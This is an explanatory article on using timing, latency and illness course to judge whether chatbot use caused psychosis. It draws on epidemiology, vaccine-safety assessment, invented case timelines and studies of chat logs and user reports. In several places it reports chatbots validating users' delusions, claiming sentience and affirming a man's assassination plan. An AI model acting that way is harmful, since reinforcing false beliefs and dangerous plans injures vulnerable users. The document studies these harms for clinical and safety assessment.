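# Using the Timing and Course of a Harm to Judge Whether an AI System Caused It

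## What timing can tell us about cause

When someone comes to harm after using a chatbot or another AI system, relatives, doctors and lawyers often point first to whether the trouble began before the person started using it or soon after. Judging cause from timing means working out how far the timing supports the claim that the system caused the harm. Doctors and regulators have done this for decades with medicines and vaccines. The practice is new for AI systems, and most cases so far concern chatbots and mental health, especially psychosis, a loss of contact with reality mainly involving delusions or hallucinations.

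Anna and Ben are invented cases. Anna, 31, has no known psychiatric history. She starts talking to a chatbot for six hours a day, and ten days later she tells her sister that she has found a coded warning in the prime numbers. Ben, 24, has spent a year withdrawing from his friends, sleeping badly and failing courses. Then he starts using a chatbot, and four months later a hospital admits him because he believes that the chatbot is a captive mind that has chosen him to rescue it.

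Timing alone does not show that the chatbot caused Anna's illness or that it did Ben no harm. Anna may have been about to fall ill anyway, and an illness nobody had noticed may explain the six-hour days. The chatbot cannot have started Ben's decline, but four months of use may have made him far sicker than he would otherwise have been.

### The dispute over the term "AI psychosis"

Newspapers would probably describe both cases as "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use the term provisionally for cases in which delusional beliefs emerge or intensify alongside sustained use of an AI application. They add that the available accounts mention hallucinations and disordered thinking far less often than delusions. In a press interview reproduced in Garson's *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, the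 psychiatrist James MacCabe proposes the term "AI delusional disorder" instead, because he sees no evidence that chatbots affect any feature of psychosis other than delusions.

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, objects to the name for a different reason. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), he says it implies direct causation, and he prefers "AI-associated psychosis". The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) describes the phenomenon as a contemporary form of familiar illness, but grants that a program that answers back makes collusion with a delusion easier. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) choose "AI-associated delusions" and limit the term to false beliefs that user and chatbot have actively built together. That definition suits research on mechanisms but is awkward for judging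 cause, because someone has to decide what the chatbot contributed before a case can qualify. Sarma's term avoids this problem because it covers psychosis linked in time or content with chatbot use, without presuming that the chatbot caused it.

### Exposure, onset, latency and course

Four terms describe the timeline of a case. *Exposure* is contact with the AI system that might have caused the harm, including the amount and intensity of contact and the model version. *Onset* is the first sign of the harm, not the crisis that brought it to notice. *Latency* is the time from exposure, or from a marked rise in exposure, to onset. *Course*, or trajectory, is how the harm's severity changes over time, before and after exposure.

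Anna's latency is ten days if her remark to her sister was really the first sign. Ben's latency depends on which harm is in question. His general decline has none, because it came before the exposure, while his belief about the captive mind has a latency of up to four months. The onset of even a single belief can be unclear because, as the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* explains, people hold unusual and delusional ideas with every degree of conviction from 1 to 100%.

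### Cause as a difference

In epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, the usual definition of a cause is counterfactual: it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, sets it out for one person *i* at one fixed time. Let *Y*<sub>i1</sub> be the outcome if the person has the exposure and *Y*<sub>i0</sub> the outcome if the same person does not. The causal effect is the difference

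*Y*<sub>i1</sub> − *Y*<sub>i0</sub>.

An exposure is a cause of an outcome that either occurs or does not if the outcome occurs with the exposure and would not have occurred without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposure over the same period. Anna used the chatbot, so we can never observe her *Y*<sub>i0</sub>, the month she would have had without it.

Timing helps to estimate that missing term, because the best guide to how a person would have fared without the exposure is often how they were faring before it. Nothing in Anna's earlier life suggests that a delusion was coming, so the delusion looks like a departure from her expected path. Ben had been declining for a year and would be expected to decline further, so the chatbot can be responsible only for any decline beyond that. Both estimates can be wrong, because some illnesses begin abruptly in people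 who seemed well and some declines level off on their own.

A cause in this sense need not act alone. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described diseases as the product of several component causes that suffice only in combination. The *Educational note* on types of causes gives the example of a heart attack in a younger woman, where the combination may include smoking and oral contraceptives. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, similarly describe chatbots as a new source of stress acting on an existing predisposition. If Anna turns out to carry a genetic risk of psychosis, the chatbot could still be a cause, because she may have fallen ill only through the combination of the two. In that case, both are causes.

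*General causation* is whether a kind of exposure can produce a kind of harm at all. *Individual causation*, which lawyers call specific causation, is whether it did so in a particular person. According to Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, epidemiology addresses general causation. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, explains that the plaintiff in a lawsuit over a toxic exposure must prove both kinds.

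Researchers have not yet established whether chatbots can cause psychosis, which weakens every judgment about an individual case. A ten-day latency would be stronger evidence if earlier studies had shown that heavy use can bring on psychosis and how quickly it does so. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says that nobody knows for sure.

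### Starting, hastening, worsening and colouring

"The chatbot caused it" can mean several things. If Anna would never have become ill without the chatbot, it started her illness. If she would have become ill two years later anyway, the chatbot hastened the illness. If she was already ill, the chatbot may have made her illness more severe than it would otherwise have been. Or it may have changed only the content of her delusion, so that without it she would have been just as ill at the same time, but with a delusion about something else.

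Anna's timeline cannot show whether the chatbot started her psychosis or hastened it. Her history up to the day of the assessment would be the same whether, without the chatbot, she would have stayed well for life or fallen ill in two years. Höfler's definition handles this by fixing the time at which the outcome is compared. In either case, she would not have been psychotic this month without the chatbot, so it is a cause of her being ill now.

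When AI only colours a delusion, it is easy to mistake it for the cause because it features so prominently. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis, points out that patients have long had delusions about radio and television speaking to them, and that no one reasonably blames the radio or television. A delusion can feature AI even when the patient has never used it. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026) reports a search of health records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes concerned AI. For 28 of them, the notes recorded delusions about AI but no conversations with an AI system.

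### Four roles and their timelines

*Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (Flathers, Roux and Torous, 2026) proposes a classification based on the AI system's role, which can be catalyst, amplifier, coauthor or object. Each role implies a different timeline.

A *catalyst* triggers new symptoms in a previously healthy person. Symptoms should therefore be absent before exposure and begin after it, or after a steep rise in it, once enough time has passed for the beliefs to form. Flathers and colleagues cite a case that looks like this, in which a father's question about pi grew into more than 300 hours of conversation and into delusions about formulas that could alter reality. Anna's case would also fit. Torous regards this role as the truest form of AI psychosis but believes it is very rare and hard to prove, especially from press reports.

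When a chatbot is an *amplifier*, meaning that it worsens existing psychiatric symptoms, the symptoms begin before the exposure, so their date of onset is weak evidence about the chatbot's role. A change in their course soon after use begins matters more, such as a slow decline that speeds up or a stable condition that worsens. Torous describes a patient who is managing a known illness well until a chatbot romance keeps the patient awake at night and away from other people.

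An AI system is a *coauthor* when it helps develop a harmful narrative. In 2021 a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Court records later showed that a companion chatbot had affirmed his description of himself as an assassin and bolstered his plan. In such a case the illness may have begun before or after the person first used the chatbot, so the useful evidence is the order in which parts of the plan appeared. If the chatbot helped develop the narrative, new parts of the plan should appear in the conversation before they appear in the person's conduct, and some should appear first in the chatbot's replies.

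When the chatbot is the *object*, it becomes the focus of a delusional belief. The illness should then follow much the same course as it would have without the chatbot, which enters the delusion only after the person has come across it. Torous gives the example of someone developing schizophrenia who starts to credit a chatbot with supernatural powers. He says the schizophrenia would probably continue to develop if the chatbot were taken away. But the object of a delusion can affect the outcome. Flathers and colleagues also cite a Florida man whose grief at losing access to his ChatGPT persona ended in a fatal encounter with police. His crisis came after the exposure ended, so a search for harm soon after *first* use would miss it.

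Ben's chatbot is plainly an object. Whether it was also an amplifier depends on how his four months of using it compare with the year before.

Clinicians have begun to apply the four roles. In the Vanderbilt study, three raters judged that 28 of the 73 patients had AI psychosis, and they rated the AI an amplifier in 18 of those cases (64.3%). Seventeen of the 28 (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, so at least seven patients must have been in a first episode that the raters thought the AI had amplified. A first episode therefore doesn't prove that the patient was well before it, since symptoms too mild for a diagnosis may have come earlier. A record that starts at the hospital admission will also make a slow onset look sudden.

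### Why coming first is not enough

The best-known treatment of these questions is *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 lecture by the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill. It listed nine aspects of an association to consider before calling it causal. The fourth was temporality: "which is the cart and which the horse?" Hill thought this question particularly relevant to diseases that develop slowly, since a peculiar diet might lead to the disease, or the early stages of the disease might lead to the diet.

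Hill refused to make any of his nine considerations an absolute requirement. Höfler argues that he should have made an exception for precedence. An outcome cannot change an exposure that came before it, and an exposure that came afterward cannot have produced the outcome. Precedence is therefore the one condition that every individual case must meet. If the dates are right, it can conclusively rule out a chatbot as the source of Ben's first symptoms.

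Timing cannot establish that a chatbot caused a harm, partly because the harm may follow chatbot use by coincidence. OpenAI has reported that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Augustin and colleagues convert this to about half a million people, at a time when the service had over 800 million weekly users. The figure does not measure how many of them the chatbot made ill. But in a population of that size, some people will fall ill within days of starting heavy use even if the chatbot plays no part.

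The illness may also have driven the use (reverse causation). Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes; the showers are an early sign of the mania and do not cause it. Heavy chatbot use could similarly be an early sign of illness.

Or a third factor may have caused both. Keith Sakata, another San Francisco psychiatrist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that drug use, trauma, sleep deprivation and fever can all trigger psychosis. People absorbed in a chatbot often stay up all night, so only the order of events can show whether lost sleep was a result of the chatbot use or a separate cause. If Anna slept well until the chatbot kept her awake, her lost sleep is part of how the chatbot led to the delusion. If she was already lying awake and opened the chatbot to pass the hours, the lost sleep is a rival explanation.

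### Why drug safety is the model

Assessors of drugs and vaccines have long faced the same problem, because a doctor's report that a patient fell ill after a dose comes with no control group. The World Health Organization's manual for such cases, *Causality assessment of an Adverse Event Following Immunization (AEFI)* (2019), separates "Can it?", which studies of populations answer, from "Did it?", which the assessor asks about one patient. To answer the second question, the assessor checks that the vaccine came before the illness and then considers every reasonable alternative, including existing illness, other drugs and the emergence of a genetically programmed disease. The assessor then classifies the evidence as consistent with the vaccine as a cause, inconsistent with it, or indeterminate. WHO cautions that a single case can seldom establish more, and that a plausible interval between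 dose and illness does not by itself suggest that the vaccine contributed. Drug assessors also look at what happens when a patient stops the drug (dechallenge) and takes it again (rechallenge), and many grade their cases with a fixed set of questions known as a causality scale.

Individual reports are still useful. The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield went on sale in the United States in 1998 after trials had found no statistically significant serious harms. Some vaccinated infants then developed intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, and at first no one could tell whether the vaccine was responsible. The cases prompted investigations, which found a higher risk in vaccinated infants, and the US advisory committee withdrew its recommendation in October 1999.

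The analogy between vaccines and AI is imperfect because a developing illness can change a person's exposure to a chatbot. A vaccine dose has a date and a standard size, but a chatbot user decides each day how long to talk, and what the user types shapes the replies.

### Who writes the reports

An AI incident report describes harm in which an AI system seems to have played a part. Readers should not presume from the report that the system caused the harm. WHO uses "adverse event" in the same way, for any untoward medical occurrence after a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. Journalists write many of the reports, often from interviews with users and relatives. Others come from treating doctors and from plaintiffs in lawsuits. Sakata said in August 2025 that he had admitted a dozen people that year for psychosis after excessive time with chatbots. Most had told him about their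 chatbot use and shown him transcripts, and he relied on relatives for the rest.

Torous advises against drawing much from press accounts, which may omit a family history of schizophrenia or other medical context. He expected a wave of such patients in his clinic and never saw one. His experience and Sakata's are compatible, since neither was counting cases in a defined population, but together they show how little we can learn about frequency from counting reports.

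Chat logs are a better source for timing. A log with its time stamps intact can date the first appearance of a strange belief to the minute, if the user typed it. However, researchers have obtained logs from few people with delusions. The largest analysis of delusional conversations that Augustin and colleagues list covers 391,562 messages but only 19 users.

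## Dating the exposure and the onset

Incident reports often give only vague dates for both the exposure and the onset. If a brother writes that his sister "got into ChatGPT last year and was in hospital by the summer", the time from first use to admission could be anywhere from five to twenty months, and the onset came at some unknown point before the admission. An assessor has to reconstruct the timeline before using it as evidence.

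### Building the timeline

Psychiatric researchers already have a procedure for dating the onset of psychosis. The Nottingham Onset Schedule is an interview form for a first psychosis, and its *DUP Version 3 (NOS-DUP)* measures how long the psychosis went untreated. The interviewer records separate dates for the prodrome (the vaguer changes that can precede psychosis, such as poor sleep or avoiding people), the first psychotic symptom, the definite diagnosis and the start of treatment. The form also has a code for each source of information and a column for "anchor events" that help the patient date a change.

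Kvig, Brinchmann and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical accessibility and duration of untreated psychosis*, used the schedule with 62 patients in northern Norway. They took key dates from the case notes, interviewed the patient, and then checked the answers against hospital records and interviews with relatives. The same order, with documents before memory, suits an AI case.

Separate dates matter because some are much easier to establish than others. In *Establishing the onset of psychotic illness* (1993), pairs of clinicians independently dated the phases of illness in 141 people with a first psychosis. The clinicians agreed well on when psychotic symptoms appeared and when the person first sought treatment, but had more difficulty dating the start of the prodrome. Patients have trouble with it too. In *Refining the NEED (Needs Examination, Evaluation and Dissemination) Methods for Use*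 (2026), Claessens, Wens and colleagues had to add an explanation of possible first symptoms to their questionnaire for people with psychotic disorders, in case respondents could not remember any.

An AI case needs dates for the exposure as well. The full list is first use, when use became intense, any change of model or memory setting, the first sign of harm, the crisis, the start of treatment and the end of use. Each entry needs an earliest possible date, a latest possible date and a source. If the patient and a relative disagree, the assessor should keep both answers, as *Prodromal symptoms and the duration of untreated psychosis* did by recording the onset according to the patient, the clinician and a family member.

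Dating a gradual change requires a threshold. The same researchers dated each symptom from when it reached a set frequency, which varied by symptom. Heavy use can have a threshold too. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) counted use as intensive if it filled most waking hours or involved repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or ran overnight. Setting the threshold before looking at the onset matters more than its exact value, so that nobody can adjust it to get a convenient latency.

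### One case, three latencies

Clara, 44, is a third invented case. For a year she uses a chatbot only for her bookkeeping. Then she starts spending whole nights with it and comes to believe that her dead father is speaking through it.

| Event | Date or range | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 12 February 2024 | Provider's welcome email |
| Poor sleep begins | January 2025 | Husband's memory |
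| Use becomes intense | 3–17 March 2025 | Chat log |
| Model update | 22 April 2025 | Model name in the chat log |
| Change of memory setting | Unknown | Clara does not remember one |
| First sign of the delusion | 20 April–2 May 2025 | Sister's memory of Easter Sunday; first typed statement in the log |
| Crisis: emergency admission | 14 June 2025 | Hospital record |
| Treatment begins | 16 June 2025 | Hospital record |
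| End of use | 14 June 2025 | Last message in the log |

If an exposure began between dates *a* and *b*, and the onset fell between dates *c* and *d*, the latency lies between *c* − *b* and *d* − *a*. For the delusion about her father, this gives:

- 433 to 445 days from first use
- 34 to 60 days from intense use
- −2 to 10 days from the model update.

The longest and shortest of these intervals differ by more than a year, even though they are all calculated from the same table of dates. If Clara's sister is right that Clara was already talking about their father's messages at Easter, the delusion came before the update, which makes the interval between them negative and means the update cannot have started the delusion.

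An investigator should count exposure from the date the alleged cause began, such as the start of the long, absorbing conversations or the day the user first received a particular model. The provider may announce a model before the user receives it, so the model name attached to each message is better evidence of that day than the announcement.

The date of first use is usually the easiest to find, but it is often the least informative. Clara spent her first year of use on invoices, which could hardly have fed a belief about her father. Real users describe similar shifts. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had lost touch with reality while using chatbots. The interviewees had often begun with practical tasks and later moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration.

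An assessor who chooses the starting point after seeing the onset can make almost any case look sudden. If a provider changes its model or memory features every 60 days, an unrelated onset still has a one-in-six chance of falling within ten days after a change. The safest practice is to choose the starting point based on the claim, before seeing the onset, and to also publish the latencies measured from other possible starting points.

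As with Ben, the answer also depends on which harm is in question. If Clara's poor sleep in January was the first sign of the whole illness, the intense use and the update both came too late to have started it.

### What 185 reports of harm contain

Few real reports allow a timeline as full as Clara's. The best evidence on this comes from Morrin and colleagues, who analysed accounts from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. The group gathered the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. It removed names and other identifiers, then passed on 137 first-hand and 100 second-hand responses. The researchers discarded duplicates, empty responses and those with too little detail, which left 95 accounts from users and 90 from people close to a user, mostly relatives and partners.

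Two clinicians coded each account, rating every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third clinician settled disagreements, and the published figures count only features rated present. Delusions were present in 102 accounts (55.1%), 50 of which also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs.

The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, and the median length of symptoms was 4 months. Subtracting one from the other does not show that harm typically began after eight months of use, because the two medians describe largely different people. Of the 64 reports that gave a length of use, 59 were first-hand, while 67 of the 84 that gave a length of symptoms were second-hand. At most 22 reports can therefore have given both, 17 from users and 5 from other people.

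Subtraction would be risky even with complete data. It gives a person's latency only if the use and the symptoms were both continuing when the person filled in the form, or if they ended together. Also, the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the individual differences. The 12-month figure does support the more modest conclusion that many of these users had a long history with chatbots, so the date of first use alone would probably be little help in identifying what set off the harm.

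Only 86 of the 185 reports (46%) gave a date for the onset. Drug safety reports have much the same problem. Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, examined 269,763 reports about diabetes medicines in the US regulator's database and found an event date in 50%. The World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre halves a report's completeness score if the time to onset is missing, a heavier penalty than for a missing age or outcome.

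The 86 dates are also coarse. The researchers plotted them by month, and most fell in the second and third quarters of 2025. When a report gives only months, a person who began heavy use in March and fell ill in April could have a latency of anywhere from 1 to 60 days. Some of the dates may not mark an onset at all. The second-hand form lists harms to tick, including hospitalisation, arrest and divorce, followed by the question "When did this happen?" A wife who ticked "hospitalisation" may well have given the date of admission.

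Users and the people close to them also described different things:

| Feature | First-hand (95 reports) | Second-hand (90 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Onset date given | 33 (35%) | 53 (59%) |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 52 (55%) | 8 (9%) |
| First presentation of a new illness | 30 (32%) | 53 (59%) |
| Loss of insight | 21 (22%) | 54 (60%) |
| Isolation | 29 (31%) | 76 (84%) |
| Intensive use | 14 (15%) | 28 (31%) |

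Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, and that relatives may report the more severe or conspicuous cases. The wording of the form accounts for some of the higher share of first presentations among second-hand reports. It has a direct question for relatives about isolation but none about earlier diagnoses. If a relative doesn't mention a previous illness, the user can easily seem to have been well before using the chatbot, so the higher share is weak evidence that those users had been well.

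The raters' own disagreements point the same way. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the presence of delusions, the raters agreed on 70.8% of reports, a kappa of 0.52. For first presentation of a new mental illness they agreed on 74.1%, which looks better, but the kappa was only 0.35. The formula implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 60%.

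The case against a chatbot often rests mainly on the claim that the person was well before using it. Two clinicians reading the same account frequently could not agree on whether it described a new illness, which is a serious problem for that argument. An assessor should check any claim in such a report that the harm was new against the medical records. The collection cannot be used to establish a typical latency, and Morrin and colleagues present it as an early safety signal that provides no evidence of causality.

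### What chat logs add

Logs can replace some of these remembered dates with recorded ones. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 4,761 conversations from the 19 users mentioned earlier, through a survey and the Human Line Project. Every user had shown signs of delusional thinking, because the researchers excluded logs without them.

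The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, such as a user endorsing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each code fitted each message from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. Human raters checked 560 of these decisions, half of them matches and half chosen at random. The model's decisions agreed with the majority of raters 77.9% of the time, a kappa of 0.566. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.613 on a related measure.

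That accuracy is good enough for describing a large collection but too low for dating an onset automatically. Among the checked decisions, the human majority rejected 116 of the model's 299 matches. In a log of 20,000 messages, the earliest match for "endorses a delusion" could easily be a false alarm from months before anything went wrong. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for filtering messages before people read them, so in a single case an investigator would use it to find passages and then read them in context.

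Context matters most when the user was writing fiction. One of the 19 users first used the chatbot to write stories and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. In such a log, the first line declaring the character alive may be part of the story. The onset is therefore best dated as a range, from the first ambiguous line to the first one the user plainly meant.

A chat log's file format determines which events can be dated. Official ChatGPT exports record the time of each message, whether from the person or the model, and which model was in use, so they can show when use became heavy and when the model changed. Only 11 of the 19 logs had usable time spans, which ran from 346 to 1,006 days. The other eight were PDF or Word files, and five of those contained a single conversation. Families who want to preserve evidence would do better to request the official export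 and keep it, since printouts may lose the dates.

An export also stores a separate branch each time a user edits a message or asks for a new reply. Moore and colleagues followed one branch through each conversation to keep the analysis manageable. Someone looking for the first appearance of an idea should read the other branches too, because the user may have first seen it in a reply they later replaced.

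Even without timestamps, a log usually preserves the order of messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used that order to study who influenced whom in 390,447 messages, also from 19 users. They found that delusional messages from the chatbot helped to predict later delusional messages from the user, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the data far better than one with influence only from user to chatbot. The effect of a single chatbot message on the user halved in about 0.8 of a user's turn, but the effects of repeated messages could add up.

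Prediction of this kind is a necessary but not sufficient sign of influence. Worsening illness, for instance, could change what a user types, drawing out more delusional replies, and also lead to more delusional messages later. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could distort the model's results, and add that deliberately inducing delusions to settle the question would be unethical. They also warn that their labels describe the content of messages, not belief, conviction, distress or clinical state. A timestamp therefore shows that a user had put an idea into words by that date, but the user may have believed it for weeks before typing it.

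### What logs leave out

A log can prove that Clara was awake at four in the morning if she sent a message then, but a night with no messages doesn't prove that she slept between midnight and six. The log also won't include symptoms from before she opened the account, unless she described them, or conversations on a second account or with another company's chatbot. If she deleted chats before exporting the log, the earliest surviving message shows only that she had started using the chatbot by that date. A welcome email, subscription receipt or bank statement may show that she started earlier.

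One patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) shows why these gaps matter. López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman with no history of psychosis who became convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. Her chat logs contained replies that encouraged the idea. But she had also gone several days without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, and her doctors counted both as risk factors. The logs would include the prescription only if she mentioned it. UCSF and Stanford researchers plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, which should make it easier to establish the order of events.

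### Errors in remembered dates

Where there are no records, the timeline depends on memory, and people misremember dates in known ways. *The Passage of Years* describes how people often date remote events too close to the present and recent events too far back. The effect on latency can be large when only one of the two dates comes from memory. An email fixes the date of Clara's first use, so any error in her sister's memory of the onset makes the latency wrong by the same amount.

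Interviewers can reduce such errors by tying questions to the calendar. *Course of avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder* recommends asking whether something has happened since a specific date, such as 15 March, instead of "within the last six months". Landmark events also help. In *A qualitative exploration of the use of calendar landmarking instruments*, Australian interviewers helped people with cancer date their first symptoms using a calendar of public holidays, local festivals and sporting events, and respondents added their own birthdays and anniversaries. Clara's sister used such a landmark when she placed the conversation on Easter Sunday.

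A landmark can also distort a date if the witness already thinks it caused the harm. After publicity in Britain blamed the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine for autism, Andrews, Miller and colleagues (2002), in *Recall bias, MMR, and autism*, studied parents of autistic children who had lost skills. Parents whose children were diagnosed after the publicity were more likely to recall the onset as shortly after the vaccination than parents of similar children diagnosed earlier. The publicity could not have changed when the earlier symptoms occurred, so it most likely changed how parents remembered them.

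Chatbot reports are open to the same bias. The Human Line Project's form attracts people who already connect the harm with a chatbot, and the press has covered particular models and updates heavily. A relative who has read that an April 2025 update made ChatGPT too flattering may remember the trouble as starting that May. An interviewer can guard against this by asking about changes in sleep, work and behaviour before mentioning the chatbot, and by asking when the relative first suspected the chatbot. Messages and emails from the time are better evidence than an interview, since nobody wrote them to support a later theory.

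Relatives' accounts may also leave more room for interpretation. In *The duration of untreated psychosis among U.S. Latinxs*, pairs of raters estimated how long each patient had been psychotic before treatment. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 using patients' reports and from 0.66 to 1.00 using caregivers' reports. But raters can agree on the wrong date, and a patient who lacked insight at the time may have missed signs that a relative noticed.

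The most damaging error is to mistake the crisis for the onset, because hospitals and police record the date of the crisis. In Clara's case, this error would lengthen the latency after the model update from at most ten days to 53. Ben entered hospital after four months of chatbot use, so in his case the error could reverse the order of chatbot use and psychosis. Half of the patients in the study by Kvig and colleagues had been psychotic for more than 18.5 weeks before adequate treatment began, and the median prodrome before psychosis was 95.5 weeks. A delay of 18.5 weeks would put the start of Ben's psychosis slightly before his first message to the chatbot. He could have had another delusion by then, although his belief in a captive mind must have started later.

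## Weighing a sudden onset

Suppose that the records confirm Anna's latency of ten days. Her relatives might argue:

1. Her delusion began ten days after she started spending six hours a day with a chatbot.
2. Delusions rarely begin so fast on their own.
3. Nothing else happened in those ten days that could have brought one on.
4. So the chatbot probably caused it.

Doctors reason this way when a patient breaks out in hives an hour after taking a new medicine. They know that drug allergies can act that fast and that hives seldom appear by chance in any given hour, and they can ask about other possible causes, such as food and insect stings. Anna's relatives know much less about how delusions begin, with or without a chatbot.

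### Short latency and rapid development

People call an onset sudden when the harm began soon after the exposure (short latency) or when it went from its first sign to full severity within days (rapid development). Either can occur without the other, since a psychosis that develops slowly can happen to start in the week that someone opens an account, and a person who has used a chatbot for years can become manic within days. The relatives know that Anna's latency was short, but the usual evidence that delusions rarely begin so fast concerns rapid development, so it supports their argument only indirectly.

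News reports often give another interval, the time since the last conversation. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. They coded the gap between AI use and the outcome as under 48 hours in 20 articles, days to weeks in 5, and months or longer in 11. Yet of the 29 articles that gave a length of use, 23 put it in months. Many of the gaps under 48 hours were therefore probably measured from the latest conversation. Anyone who talks to a chatbot every day will have talked to it within 48 hours of whatever happens to them, so such a gap is not evidence that the chatbot caused the harm.

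### How far a sudden start shifts the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how much a short latency should change an assessor's mind. It is the probability of a sudden start if the chatbot caused the harm, divided by the probability of a sudden start if it did not. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the timing = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 60% of the psychoses that chatbots cause start within 14 days of intense use, and that 30% of the psychoses that chatbots do not cause, in people who also use them intensely, start within the same 14 days. A sudden start is then twice as likely if the chatbot caused the psychosis (0.6/0.3 = 2). If the assessor's odds were 1 to 4 before considering the timing, a probability of 20%, a sudden start raises them to 1 to 2, or 33%. A later start has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, about 0.57, and lowers the odds to 1 to 7, or 12.5%. The chatbot is still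 less likely than not to be the cause after a sudden start, and it remains a real possibility after a later one, since chatbots may also cause harm gradually.

All three inputs are illustrative, and no study has measured any of them. The 60% may well be too high. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes users who drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and finds that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Morrin and colleagues suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use, based on the median of 12 months' use in their reports. But some cases develop faster. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists the timing of published cases, including that of the UCSF patient who believed that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself. Her symptoms emerged after about two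 sleepless nights of intense use.

The 30% matters even more, because it depends on how often an illness that is already developing leads people to a chatbot. Some people become psychotic within a year of starting intense use for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If their illness did not affect when they started, their onsets would be spread evenly across the year, and only 14/365, or 3.8%, would come in the first 14 days. If early illness often causes the intense use, many more onsets will follow within days. The table varies the 30% and keeps the other inputs at 60% and odds of 1 to 4.

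| Share of uncaused cases that start within 14 days | Likelihood ratio | Odds after a sudden start | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (illness does not affect use) | 15.6 | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |
| 30% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 60% (early illness often drives use) | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A ten-day latency could therefore be strong evidence or worthless, depending on a number that nobody knows. In an individual case, an assessor can at least look for signs that the illness began before the heavy use. If Anna was sleeping, working and writing to friends as usual until the day her heavy use began, her case belongs nearer the top row.

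The starting odds are also uncertain. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available figures, from the Vanderbilt search of health records. Raters judged the chatbot a catalyst in only three of the 28 patients with AI psychosis. Using 3 in 28 as the prior probability that a chatbot started an illness would be a mistake, because the 28 were patients whose notes already described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. The raters also had to consider whether symptoms came before the use, so an assessor who then multiplied by a ratio for timing would count some of the same evidence twice.

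### How fast these harms begin without AI

Many first psychoses develop over months or years. According to *What is schizophrenia*, about 75–80% of people who develop schizophrenia first have a prodrome (a period of early symptoms), usually lasting years. Depressive symptoms tend to come first, on average 52 months before the first hospital admission. *A transdiagnostic prodrome for severe mental disorders* used software to search health records and found that early symptoms lasted a median of 24 months before psychotic disorders and 26 months before bipolar disorder. *Can We Detect the Undetected?* also used health records and found a shorter median of 12 to 13 months before a first psychosis.

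These figures seem to support Anna's relatives, but a delusion can appear quickly at the end of a long prodrome. Anna may have been in one for a year without anyone noticing, in which case her ten days cover only the last stage. Most of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were in a first psychotic episode, yet 24 had previously had outpatient treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

Some people have no recognisable prodrome. In the study that found the 24-month median, the software detected no early symptoms in 3,660 of 26,975 people with severe mental disorders (14%), though some of them may have had symptoms that nobody wrote down. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes a diagnosis, acute and transient psychotic disorder, for psychoses that begin without a prodrome and reach their greatest severity within two weeks.

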